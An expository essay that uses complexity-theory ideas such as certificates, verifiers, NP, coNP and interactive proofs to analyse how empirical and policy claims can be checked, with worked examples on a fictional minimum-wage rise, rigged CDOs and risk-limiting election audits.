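# Complexity-class analogies for verifying empirical and policy claims

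## Certificates, verifiers and the complexity classes behind the comparison

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much time, memory or communication solving a problem takes as the problem grows. One of its central classes is NP, the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly. A certificate, or witness, is evidence supplied with an answer, and a verifier is the procedure, person or body that examines both and accepts or rejects the answer. For example, a finished sudoku can be checked in a minute, however long it took to solve.

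The comparison applies this picture to societal claims, meaning empirical or policy statements about people, institutions or their environment that somebody asks others to accept. Suppose a ministry claims that a job-training programme raised its participants' earnings. Researchers may have spent three years establishing this, but a voter has only an afternoon to check it. If the claim behaved like an NP problem, the researchers could provide something short that the voter could check in that time, even with no reason to trust them. How reasonable that hope is depends on what the definition of NP guarantees, which is less than the slogan "hard to find, easy to check" suggests.

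### Decision problems, P and NP

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of one form. "Is this whole number composite?" is a decision problem, and "Is 91 composite?" is one instance of it. Complexity theorists write an instance as a string of symbols x, and they identify the problem with the set L of all strings whose answer is "yes". They measure how the running time of a program that is correct on every instance grows with the length of x. A single instance has no difficulty in this sense, because either a program that only prints "yes" or one that only prints "no" answers it correctly.

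Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official statement of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute, defines P as the class of problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time, meaning that a fixed power of the length of x, such as n² or n³, limits the number of steps. Polynomial time is a stand-in for "feasible", and an imperfect one. A program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish on an input of length 10, as Cook himself points out. NP then has this definition:

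x is in L if and only if there is a short w such that V(x, w) accepts.

Here w is the certificate and V is the verifier, which must run in polynomial time. "Short" means that the length of w is below some fixed power of the length of x. Every problem in P is also in NP, since V can solve the problem without using w.

One example is subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up exactly to a target. For the list 141, 187, 236, 318, 402, 459, 573, 641, 728, 866 and the target 1,944, a person without a better method would go through the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets one at a time. Somebody who has found the answer can present 187, 318, 573 and 866, and three additions confirm it. With 100 numbers there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ subsets. A machine that tried a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, while checking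 a proposed subset never takes more than 99 additions.

Some methods are faster than trying every subset, and the problem is easy when the numbers are small, but nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every list of long numbers. Cook counts subset-sum among the NP-complete problems. These are the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, making P equal to NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most complexity theorists believe they do, partly because so many programmers and engineers have looked for such an algorithm and failed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling the question, a prize that Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* describes as probably too low.

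Micali (2000) points out in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that even if P and NP differ, a large gap between solving and checking is guaranteed only for some inputs, which may be rare. For easy problems, those in P, the definition of NP does not guarantee that checking takes less computation than solving.

Finding a certificate can also take more work than finding the answer. Micali distinguishes accepting, which is working out alone what is true, from proving, which is conveying it to others. On his account, a mathematician might convince herself in a few months but need more than a lifetime to find an explanation that a reader with limited patience could follow. NP-complete problems are a partial exception. Given a fast procedure that only answers "yes" or "no" to subset-sum, one can ask whether the target is still reachable without 141, remove 141 if so, and repeat for each number on the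 list. After ten questions, the remaining numbers are the certificate.

A very short certificate can also help only so much. A solver without a certificate can run the verifier on every possible one, so a certificate of b bits saves at most a factor of about 2ᵇ in time. *A Verifier Hierarchy* (Kaptein, 2025) spells out this simulation. The subset-sum certificate above is ten bits long, with one bit per number to mark whether it is in the subset. Any question with a ten-bit certificate can be answered without it in at most 1,024 checks.

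### Completeness and soundness

The party that supplies the certificate is the prover. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, requires two properties of any proof system. Completeness means that for every true claim, some prover can get the verifier to accept it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim whatever the prover does, except with small probability if the check involves chance. Both are needed because a verifier could be complete just by accepting every claim, or sound just by rejecting every claim.

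Soundness is why the verifier need not trust the prover. If a dishonest prover offers 141, 236, 641 and 866, the sum is 1,884 and the check fails. If the same prover offers the right four numbers, the check succeeds, as it would for an expert or a lucky guesser. The prover's reputation and motive don't affect the result. Goldreich even says that a verifier who trusts the prover needs no proof.

Only the certificate w is untrusted. The instance x comes from outside the exchange, and the verifier takes it as given. A prover who could also edit the list of ten numbers could make any target reachable, and the additions would still be correct.

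### Programs that certify their own answers

The prover can be a program. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, describe programs that output a certificate with every answer, so that a small trusted checker can verify the answers of a large untrusted program. In their main example, a sorting program takes a list a and returns a list b. The result is correct if b is in increasing order (ties allowed) and holds exactly the entries of a. One pass through b is enough to check the order. The second condition is about as hard to check as sorting itself, unless the program also reports where each entry came from. For a = (40, 10, 30), it would return b = (10, 30, 40) and the certificate (2, 3, 1), because the entries of b were second, third and first in a.

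The checker confirms that b is in order, that each entry of b equals the entry of a at the stated position, and that no position falls outside the list or occurs twice. Without the test for repeats, a broken program could return (10, 10, 10) with the certificate (2, 2, 2) and pass, because the output is in order and matches a at every stated position. The checker marks each position as it reads the certificate, so it finds position 2 already marked and reports an error. The whole check takes time proportional to the length of the list.

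Other certificates would also work, but they differ in length and in how much work they require. A program that sorts by swapping neighbours could log every swap for the checker to replay. That log is trivial to produce, but for 1,000 numbers it can have 499,500 entries, compared with 1,000 for the list of positions. Or the program could supply nothing and leave the checker to sort the list again. The choice of format depends only on what "sorted" means, so one checker works for every sorting program.

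Making a program certify its own output can take much less work than proving the program correct. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line step of a compiler, the software that translates source code into machine code, whose full proof of correctness took about 10,000 lines and more than a person-year. Making the same kind of step certify its output took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. Certification gives a weaker guarantee because it covers only the runs that have happened.

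### When one short certificate is not enough

When the swindler's certificate fails because its four numbers add up to 1,884, the verifier learns only that this subset misses the target. Showing that no subset hits it is a different task. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Is this target out of reach?" is one of them, because a subset that hits the target certifies the "no". A "yes" sometimes has a short certificate too, for instance when every number on the list is even and the target is odd. Nobody knows a kind of certificate that works for every unreachable target, and Cook reports the general belief that none exists for the complement of any NP-complete problem. Some problems do have short certificates for both answers. For example, a drawing shows that a network can lie flat without crossing lines. Kuratowski proved that every other network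 contains one of two forbidden patterns, so pointing out that pattern certifies that no such drawing exists.

Claims about what is largest or best are harder still to verify. Arora and Barak (2007) use them to introduce the polynomial hierarchy in *Computational Complexity*. In an example from the book's introduction, a host knows which pairs of acquaintances don't get along and wants the largest party without a quarrel. The claim that twenty of them can dine in peace has a short certificate, the guest list. The claim that twenty is the maximum has no obvious short certificate, because it means that there is a peaceful party of twenty and that every party of twenty-one contains a quarrel. The hierarchy ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in such statements. NP needs a single "there is" and coNP a single "for all", while the next level up allows statements of the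 form "there is an x such that for all y, the check succeeds". Much policy advice has that form, since calling an option the best means comparing it with every alternative, including those nobody wrote down.

If the number of alternations may grow with the size of the instance, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. In a two-player game, for example, White has a winning position if there is a move such that for every reply there is another move, and so on until White wins. A certificate for this claim would have to answer every possible line of play, and there is no guarantee that it can be written compactly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, follow the same progression with debate, a procedure in which two provers argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. They reach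 PSPACE in theory, but call their complexity arguments "analogies only".

An interactive proof replaces the written certificate with questions. Arora and Barak illustrate it with Marla, who claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur doubts her, so he pours the two into unmarked cups in random order while her back is turned and asks her which is which. He does this 50 times. Someone who can't tell them apart would guess correctly every time with probability 1 in 2⁵⁰, roughly one in a thousand trillion.

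If Arthur's questions followed a fixed script, Marla could predict them all and write out her answers in advance. The transcript would then be an ordinary NP certificate, so interaction would add nothing to NP. With random questions, interaction reaches all of PSPACE. The taste test is also a rare textbook proof about the physical world. It is sound because Arthur pours the drinks himself and Marla can't see his choice. The test is strict, too, since a taster who is right nine times in ten would pass all 50 rounds only about once in 200 attempts.

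An oracle machine is an algorithm that can query whether a string belongs to some fixed set and receive the correct answer in a single step, without being able to inspect how the answer was produced. Complexity theorists use oracles to study what would become feasible if some hard problem could be solved this way. The results depend on the choice of oracle. Cook mentions one oracle relative to which P equals NP and others relative to which they differ. For societal claims, an oracle can stand for human judgement or for a world model, meaning the assumptions about causes, behaviour and values that lead from evidence to a verdict. The oracle's answers are correct by definition in the mathematics, but it is a substantial assumption that the answers of people or an economic model are correct.

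### Four assumptions in the definition

The definition of NP requires a fixed statement, an input the verifier can read, a single verifier that everybody accepts, and that the verifier's output defines the right answer. Subset-sum clearly meets all four conditions. A societal claim may lack any of them, and the claim about the training programme could easily lack all four.

"Some of these numbers add up to 1,944" has a fixed meaning before anyone looks for a certificate, whereas "The programme raised its participants' earnings" doesn't until someone specifies the period, the comparison group, and whether the claim is about the average or most participants. A prover who may settle those points after seeing the data has a much easier job than the definition of NP allows. Namjoshi and Zuck raise the same problem within computer science, listing as an open question how to certify machine-learning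 models on tasks whose specification is imprecise or incomplete.

The verifier is given the instance x as a finite string, and it can read every symbol because its time limit grows with the length of x. For the training programme, x would have to include at least the participants' pay records, and the ministry making the claim may be the only party that holds them. A verifier that can draw its own random sample is better off, but it still needs access to something the prover does not control. Irving and colleagues give the simple example of a coin toss whose result nobody reveals, where no amount of argument helps the verifier determine the result.

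The definition requires only that some suitable V exists, and everyone then uses the same one. Goldreich acknowledges that this agreement is social even in mathematics, where the "self-evident" steps of a proof are those that people commonly agree on. Similarly, Namjoshi and Zuck note that the forbidden patterns in networks may not convince a reader who has never heard of Kuratowski's theorem. That reader can study the proof, but two economists who disagree about whether comparing participants with non-participants counts as evidence may have nothing comparable to consult.

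The fourth assumption, and the easiest to miss, is that the verifier cannot be wrong about which claims are true. This holds for NP because L is defined as the set of strings for which V accepts some certificate. Micali likewise explicitly uses "true" in his paper to mean derivable in a given theory. Suppose the ministry accepts a claim if a published trial reports a statistically significant gain. This rule is quick to apply, and the certificate is a single article. The claims with such a trial fit the NP picture, but some of the programmes behind them did nothing for anyone's earnings. How often the rule accepts a useless programme or rejects a good one is an empirical question about trials and journals, and no theorem about NP bears on it.

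## Turning a societal claim into a statement that can be checked

"Raising the minimum wage cost jobs" is an ordinary societal claim, but no procedure could accept or reject it as stated. Before a verifier can check it, someone has to specify the place, the period, the group of workers, the comparison, the threshold, the data source and the rule for accepting the claim. Each of these choices makes the check easier but gives up part of what people meant by the sentence.

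### Encoding the minimum-wage claim

The invented state of Northland raised its hourly minimum wage from $10 to $12 on 1 January 2023, while its neighbours Eastland and Westland stayed at $10. Naming Northland narrows the claim from minimum wages in general to one rise in one place, so the claim no longer covers what an $18 minimum would do in a poorer state. It also lets the prover choose the place that best supports their case. If twenty states raised their minimum, an opponent of the policy will cite the one where employment did worst.

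The statement also needs a time period. Comparing December 2022 with December 2023 misses employers who cut staff as soon as the law passed, and restaurants that would have opened in 2025 but never did. An employers' association might reasonably ask for five years. A longer window captures more of the law's effect, but also more of the effects of other changes in the state.

The choice of group matters because a small effect is hard to detect in a large group. If 3 million people work in Northland, a loss of 6,000 jobs is 0.2% of the total, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. So suppose the claim covers only restaurant workers, many of whom earn close to the minimum wage. It then leaves out shop assistants and carers, as well as any change in who holds the restaurant jobs. If restaurants replace teenagers with more experienced staff, the number of jobs stays the same, and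 teenagers who can't find work could reasonably object that the claim overlooks their loss.

The comparison is the hardest choice. "Cost" compares what happened with what would have happened without the rise, and there are no records of a Northland that kept its $10 minimum. Say restaurant employment there fell from 200,000 to 198,000, while it grew by 2% in Eastland and shrank by 3% in Westland. Had Northland followed Eastland without the rise, it would have had 204,000 restaurant jobs, so the rise reduced employment by 6,000. Had it followed Westland, it would have had 194,000, so the rise increased employment by 4,000. Choosing a neighbour means choosing a small world model, and people who disagree about the model will disagree about the sign of the effect, even with the same payroll figures.

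If the claim is taken literally, a single lost job makes it true. A threshold of 2,000 jobs, or 1% of the starting number, restricts it to losses that most people would call substantial, though if 1,900 jobs were lost, the people who had held them might disagree. No threshold can settle a disagreement about values. A supporter of the rise could argue that a raise of up to 20% for everyone else justifies even 6,000 lost jobs.

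Payroll-tax records count reported jobs, so they count a cook with two jobs twice and miss a dishwasher paid off the books. They may not show hours, so if all 198,000 restaurant workers went from 30 hours a week to 29, the count wouldn't change, even though the lost hours would equal 6,600 thirty-hour jobs. A household survey could show the shorter hours, but it covers only a sample of people. Statistical agencies also revise their figures, so the encoding has to name a release date.

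The last choice is the acceptance rule, and the simplest one accepts the claim if the shortfall is at least 2,000 jobs. But suppose the growth rates of Northland and Eastland have differed by as much as 3.5 percentage points in years when neither state changed its minimum wage. That is 7,000 jobs out of 200,000, so a shortfall of 6,000 could easily be chance, and a cautious rule would reject the claim if the shortfall were below 7,000. Unions would presumably favour the cautious rule and employers the simple one, and their preferences would reverse if the claim were "the rise did no harm".

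With Eastland as the comparison and the simple rule, the encoded claim is as follows. According to the payroll-tax records released on 1 July 2024, Northland had at least 2,000 fewer restaurant jobs in December 2023 than it would have had if its restaurant employment had grown since December 2022 at Eastland's rate. Checking this takes four numbers from the records and a minute of arithmetic. The shortfall is 200,000 × 1.02 − 198,000 = 6,000 jobs, so the claim passes. The verifier doesn't have to search for anything and needs no certificate beyond the data. All the difficulty is now in the seven choices, and the arithmetic can't show whether they were good.

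The timing of these choices also matters. If the prover can choose after seeing the data, the claim becomes "some version of this claim passes". Three periods, four groups, five comparisons and two data sources give 120 versions. If a harmless rise had a 5% chance of passing each one independently, at least one would pass with probability 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or about 99.8%. Versions that share data are not independent, so the probability would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. A passing version that the prover picked this way is nearly worthless as a certificate. The verifier can insist that the prover commit to one version before the data exist. It could also demand that all 120 versions pass, but then many true claims would fail.

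### Claim forms and the classes they resemble

Other claims about the same rise still contain "there is" or "for all" once encoded. The pattern of these phrases suggests a complexity class and a kind of certificate for each claim.

| Claim form | Minimum-wage example | Logical shape | Class it resembles | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A case exists | "Some county lost 5% of its restaurant jobs" | There is a case that passes the check | NP | The county and its job counts |
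| No case exists | "No county lost 5% of its restaurant jobs" | Every case fails the check | coNP | No short one in general; a single county refutes the claim |
| This policy meets its target | "The shortfall against Eastland stayed below 2,000 jobs" | One calculation on agreed data | P | None beyond the data |
| This policy survives every objection | "Defenders of the $12 minimum can answer whatever critics bring up" | For every objection there is a reply, for every rejoinder a further reply, and so on | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy for one round; PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow | A plan of replies to every line of attack, with no guarantee of a short one |
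| No better policy exists | "No other wage schedule does more for low earners" | Every alternative scores no higher | coNP if scoring is quick, otherwise higher | No short one in general; one better schedule refutes the claim |

The last row looks simpler than the problem of the largest peaceful party, which needed both a "there is" and a "for all", because naming the policy removes the "there is". But scoring a wage schedule adds another alternation if it requires working out how employers would best respond. The row on objections also assumes a rule for what counts as an objection, which is rarely available. A critic of the minimum wage can bring up anything, unlike a chess player, who is limited to legal moves.

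A claim's shape sets only an upper limit on how hard the claim is to check. Suppose Northland has 100 counties and the claim is that no twenty of them together lost more than 10,000 jobs. This claim has the coNP shape, and there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose twenty counties, but we can check it by adding up the twenty largest losses.

### One claim is not an infinite family

Complexity classes describe the worst case over an infinite family of questions, so even a carefully encoded claim has no class of its own. The class we assign it depends on which family we treat it as part of. The Northland claim, for example, is an instance of "Did employment in one region fall short of another's by at least k?", which is easy, but also of "Is this statement of arithmetic true?", which no algorithm can answer in general.

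For a single claim, the actual numbers are more informative than the complexity class. "No county lost 5% of its restaurant jobs" has the form of a coNP problem, but with 100 counties the check takes only 100 divisions. A claim can also be in P and still be impractical for most people to check, if checking it means running a ten-year trial and then comparing two averages. Complexity theory counts the steps of computation but not the length or cost of the trial.

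### Is checking easier than producing?

The AI-safety researcher John Wentworth argues in a post titled *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking is not always easier than producing. People who know the P versus NP question often assume that it is, but NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so generalizing from it assumes the conclusion. As a counterexample, Wentworth notes that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

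One commenter replied that for any fixed decision problem, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can always ignore the proof and run the solver. That is correct, but Wentworth's example compares writing a program of one's choice with judging someone else's, which is closer to the position of a voter reading a ministry's report.

Another commenter argued that hard cases exist but nobody has to accept them, using a pile of sand as an example. It is easy to make a pile more than six inches tall, and easy to check that a twelve-inch pile qualifies. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but whoever ordered the pile can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who ordered a program can send it back if it is unclear whether it stops.

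The reply was that "try again" is a poor defence against an adversary, who will look for cases that seem clear but are wrong, so the verifier has to handle every possible input. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error or fraud. The sand-pile commenter agreed that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, but thought this mattered less than it seems. The defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place, but once somebody finds it, others can usually confirm it quickly. Delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. A third participant was unconvinced, because a helper can keep finding flaws without ever establishing that none are left.

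The rejoinder also cited juries, which are notoriously unreliable. This suggests that a lawyer can point out a real flaw in the other side's case without the jurors being able to confirm it. Another commenter objected that jurors may instead misunderstand the court's criteria or ignore them. Any of these could explain juries' bad reputation, so it is weak evidence on whether ordinary people can check an argument when someone shows them where it fails.

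The AI researcher Jason Wei is more optimistic in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He points out that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works, even though it takes a team of engineers years to build. Under his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that machine checking will spread from proofs and code to all knowledge work. Documents would then carry a checklist showing that several language models have confirmed, for example, that the factual claims are accurate.

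Wei qualifies his slogan by saying that some claims take far longer to check than to make. One of his examples is close to a societal claim. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. He also points out that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does in a maths competition. Encoding a claim is this kind of preparation.

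His five conditions for a task that AI can learn are useful for judging the Northland example. Everyone should agree on what a good solution is, checking should be fast, many solutions should be checkable at once, the verdict should track quality closely, and there should be a scale for ranking solutions. Once everyone accepts the seven choices, the encoded claim does well on four of these. It fails on tracking quality, because the verdict depends on the assumption that Northland would have moved like Eastland. Having several models check that "factual claims are accurate" wouldn't fix this, because they could all confirm the 6,000 without checking Westland.

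The encoded claim therefore behaves as Wei describes, while the original one supports Wentworth. Making the original claim takes a second, checking it takes years, and a motivated prover has 120 versions to choose from. Asking for a clearer case doesn't help much, because a researcher can't make the effect larger the way one can add sand to a pile. If the true loss is 3,000 jobs and ordinary fluctuations reach 7,000, an honest prover has no clearer case to offer, and a verifier that sends back every borderline case will keep rejecting true claims, so the check lacks completeness. This difficulty differs from the hardness in Wentworth's example, since the computations are all trivial. The point about confirming flaws also holds up well. If a critic shows that replacing Eastland with Westland turns 6,000 lost jobs into 4,000 extra ones, anybody can check that in a minute.

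### A precise claim that buyers cannot check

A claim can be hard to check even without vagueness or noise, when it is precise, its data are public and everyone agrees on the model. Financial derivatives, contracts whose payout depends on other assets or events, are an example. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) begins with a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller made the number by multiplying two primes and can easily estimate the payout. The buyer would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in any plausible time. The seller could provide the factors as a certificate, but the paper's main result concerns a more realistic product for which nobody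 knows of a certificate.

That product is the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, which pools loans and sells claims on their payments. A shorter version of the paper describes a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which has a 10% chance of default and otherwise pays $1 million. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million. The buyer loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand if defaults are independent.

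Now suppose the bank sells many of these products. Its loans fall into classes, such as loans in one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are lemons, and all their loans will default. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only a range for how many there are. The bank claims that it assigned loans to pools at random, in which case no pool should have many loans from lemon classes. Everything else is public, including the contents of every pool, and both sides agree on how likely good loans are to default.

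A bank can rig a pool with relatively few lemons. In the paper's simplified model, a good loan defaults with probability one half, so a pool of 400 good loans has about 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the product pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 loans default. If all the loans are good, it fails to pay about once in a thousand times. If 60 of them are lemons, which always default, the expected number of defaults is 60 + 340/2 = 230, and the product fails about half the time. In general, a small multiple of √D lemons is enough to rig a pool of D loans. The bank rigs some of its pools this way, so the portfolio as a whole pays less than the buyers expect.

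To look for rigging, one can draw a network with the classes on one side, the products on the other, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. Random pooling scatters the lines evenly. In a rigged portfolio, some group of classes and some group of products have unusually many lines between them, so detecting the rigging is the same problem as detecting a planted dense subgraph. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of lemon classes and confirm that no group of products contains too many of them, without learning which classes are really bad. With 100 lemons among 10,000 classes, there are about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ sets to check.

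"This portfolio is rigged" is an existence claim, and the overloaded products and the classes they share are enough to prove it. An honest bank has to show that no such set of products exists, and Arora and colleagues report that computer scientists generally believe there is no simple way to prove this. Being honest therefore doesn't help the bank convince anyone. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the tampering even after they have lost their money.

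The paper measures the damage by the lemon cost, which is the drop in expected payout when the number of lemon classes goes from zero to its maximum and the seller places them as harmfully as possible. Let N be the number of classes, M the number of products, D the number of loans in each pool and n the expected number of lemon classes. Selling the loans without derivatives has a lemon cost of n. For all-or-nothing products, the cost is about n·N/(M√D) with random pools and n·√(N/M) with rigged ones. With four times as many classes as products and 400 loans in each pool, these come to 0.2n and 2n, ignoring constant factors, so a buyer who can't rule out rigging is worse off than without derivatives.

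Ordinary CDOs lose value gradually once defaults pass the threshold. For them, the same numbers give a cost of 0.01n without rigging and 0.1n with it, again a tenfold increase, but even the rigged product does better than no derivative at all. The paper's conclusion that derivatives can make the lemon problem worse therefore depends on the all-or-nothing design, at least for a single layer of CDOs.

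These results depend on an assumption stronger and more specialised than P ≠ NP. It says that, for certain ranges of the sizes involved, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell two kinds of random network apart with any fixed advantage over guessing. In the first kind, every product gets D random classes. In the second, 2n classes and m products are first picked at random, and each of those products then gets d of its D classes from the chosen 2n. Nobody has proved the assumption. Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest form consistent with the best algorithms known to them, and they acknowledge that better algorithms would weaken their results.

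In the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, Keith Irwin objected that the paper doesn't calculate the time needed for CDOs of real sizes, and that a buyer may only need an approximate price. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* reports a similar remark by Mike Trick, that computers often solve NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP) in practice, and replies that the paper doesn't rely on worst-case hardness. Barak made the same point to Irwin, explaining that if the paper's assumption is true, the problem is hard on exactly the random networks that this kind of pooling produces. He admitted that the paper didn't study real derivatives thoroughly, but expected real markets to be harder to analyse than the model. He also noted that people price these products by simulation,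 which would miss a planted subgraph.

Irwin's objection about size is serious. Arora and colleagues say that most of their effects are already significant when the sizes are in the thousands, but a trap of that size can be easy to find. Suppose there are 10,000 classes and 2,500 products with 400 loans each, and every loan in a product comes from a different class. Two honest products have about 16 classes in common. If the bank fills 25 products with 60 lemons each from the same 100 classes, any two of those products have about 48 in common. A laptop could quickly find the trap by checking all 3.1 million pairs of products. To hide it, the bank would need many more lemon classes, so that rigged products overlap less, but then honest pools would start to fail as well. The theorem describes what happens as markets grow, and it doesn't give the size at which the trap becomes hard to find.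 *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, a later paper on a different product, does give concrete sizes. For two small settings of its parameters, pricing takes on the order of 10¹⁸ or 10²⁴ queries, enough to give a firm with more computing power a real advantage.

Changing how the seller builds the products may work better than trying to detect the rigging. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) shows that if the seller has to construct derivatives of a certain form, the placement of lemons affects their value only slightly. The constructions use expander graphs, which are sparse networks with very evenly spread connections. A commenter on the CITP post suggested a simpler method, in which buyer and seller assign the loans together using a random number generator that both can inspect. The seller then doesn't control where the lemons go, so the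 buyer has no rigging to detect.

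## Checking a claim about the world from a random sample

The definition of NP lets the verifier read the whole input, but for a claim about society the input is usually a population of people, payments or votes that is too large to read in full. The verifier has to sample it instead, so even an honest check can reach the wrong answer by chance. In the most favorable cases, of which election audits are probably the best, a few hundred records are enough to check a claim about millions.

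### Auditing a referendum

Suppose Northland holds a referendum on keeping its $12 minimum wage. One million people vote on paper, machines scan the ballots, and the reported result is 505,000 for, 485,000 against and 10,000 blank or invalid. The losing side suspects that the machines miscounted. A full hand count would settle the matter, but it would be slow and expensive.

In a risk-limiting audit, officials read randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have strong evidence for the reported outcome. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong, whether because of a bug, a broken scanner or fraud. The audit is perfectly complete, since even a full count would confirm a correct outcome,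 and the risk limit is its soundness error. A 10% risk limit means that if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 10% chance of missing the error. People sometimes misread it as a 10% chance that the final outcome is wrong.

The cheapest version, the ballot-level comparison audit, uses the machines' reading of each individual ballot. The election office commits to these readings, and the auditors then compare them with the paper for ballots drawn at random. At a 10% risk limit they can stop after n ballots if

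n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4(o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

Here m is the diluted margin, the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. In the sample, the machine overstated the lead by one vote on o₁ ballots, for example by reading a blank ballot as "for", and by two votes on o₂ ballots, by reading "against" as "for". It understated the lead by one vote on u₁ ballots and by two votes on u₂ ballots.

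Northland's lead is 20,000 votes out of a million ballots, so m is 0.02. If every ballot in the sample matches its reading, the audit can stop after 4.8/0.02 = 240 ballots. A single one-vote overstatement raises that to 310, and a single two-vote overstatement to 590.

Most of the constant 4.8 comes from a short argument. If the reported outcome is wrong, the machines overstated the lead by at least 20,000 votes. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to that error, so at least 10,000 ballots, or 1% of the total, were misread. The chance that 230 random draws miss all of them is at most 0.99²³⁰, or just under 10%. For other margins, the same reasoning gives a sample of about 4.6/m ballots. Lindeman and Stark adapted their rule from Stark (2010), *Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits*. The derivation in UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*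 assumes that a ballot could contain an error 3.9% larger than is really possible, which raises 4.6 to 4.8. Without this assumption, a single two-vote error in the sample would force a full count, even if the auditors had only pulled the wrong ballot from the box.

Turnout affects the sample size only through m. At a 2% margin, 240 ballots are enough for an electorate of 20,000 or 100 million, because the chance of drawing a misread ballot depends on the share of misread ballots, not their number. Closer results require larger samples, and a margin of 0.2% takes 2,400 ballots. Lowering the risk limit from 10% to 1% doubles the sample.

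The machines' readings act as a certificate that reduces the number of ballots auditors must check, even though nobody trusts the readings. Without them, auditors can only check whether the sample itself favours the winner. Lindeman and Stark calculate that this kind of audit takes 3,860 ballots on average if the winner really has 52% of the vote. With the same four-point lead, a comparison audit, which uses the readings, takes 120, or about 32 times fewer.

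The number of ballots an audit must check also depends on how finely the readings divide them. Georgia's 2022 audit compared totals for whole batches of ballots, and Stark (2023) reports that officials tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. He calculates that a finer-grained method would have needed about 1,300.

### What the audit depends on

The city of Merced, California, ran such an audit after its election in November 2011. Its voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots, so the county scanned all 7,120 of them and Kai Wang, a doctoral student, wrote software to interpret the images. His totals gave the same winners as the official ones, with a 192-vote lead in the mayoral race. The organisers posted his readings on a website before the audit began. Then each of the four people present contributed two digits to a seed for a public random number generator, which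 picked 198 ballots. All 198 matched Wang's readings, so the audit stopped.

These precautions prevent cheating. If the readings could change after the draw, a dishonest office would only have to correct the 198 that were drawn. If an official could predict the draw, the office could put its errors in readings that would not be drawn. Since several people contribute to the seed, one honest participant is enough to prevent this. The auditors also need a manifest, a list of how many ballots each box holds, to turn a random number into a ballot they can find, and ballots in a box missing from the manifest can never be drawn.

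The audit also works because many ballots must be misread to produce the wrong winner, unless the lead was very small. Most societal claims lack this protection, since a single wrong assumption can reverse the conclusion. A judge who checks a few random sub-claims of a long argument therefore learns little unless a false conclusion would require many false sub-claims.

The audit assumes that the paper records show how people voted. If somebody had swapped 10,000 genuine ballots for forged ones before the scan, machines and auditors would read the same forgeries, and the audit would stop after 240 ballots without finding a discrepancy. It would also miss a touchscreen machine's printing errors if voters had never looked at the paper records it printed for them. Lindeman and Stark therefore want separate evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. Without it, they write, the audit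 "might be mere theater". In the complexity analogy, the ballots are the instance x, and locks, seals and observers are needed to keep a prover from editing them.

### Populations without a list

Merced's auditors could ask for a specific ballot, but somebody investigating who receives a government payment may have no list of recipients to choose from and may only see cases as they turn up. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, study a verifier in this position. They model the population as a probability distribution over n categories. The verifier receives independent random draws from it, while the prover knows the whole distribution. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, call the verifier data-poor and the prover data-rich.

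Completeness and soundness each have to hold with probability at least 2/3, but soundness covers only claims that are far from true. If a claim is false but nearly true, the verifier may accept or reject it. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the shares they give to any one set of categories. If one distribution gives a set 30% and the other gives it 50%, and no other set differs by more, the distance is 0.2. Like the margin in an election, this distance matters because a claim that is only slightly false is hard to tell from a true one.

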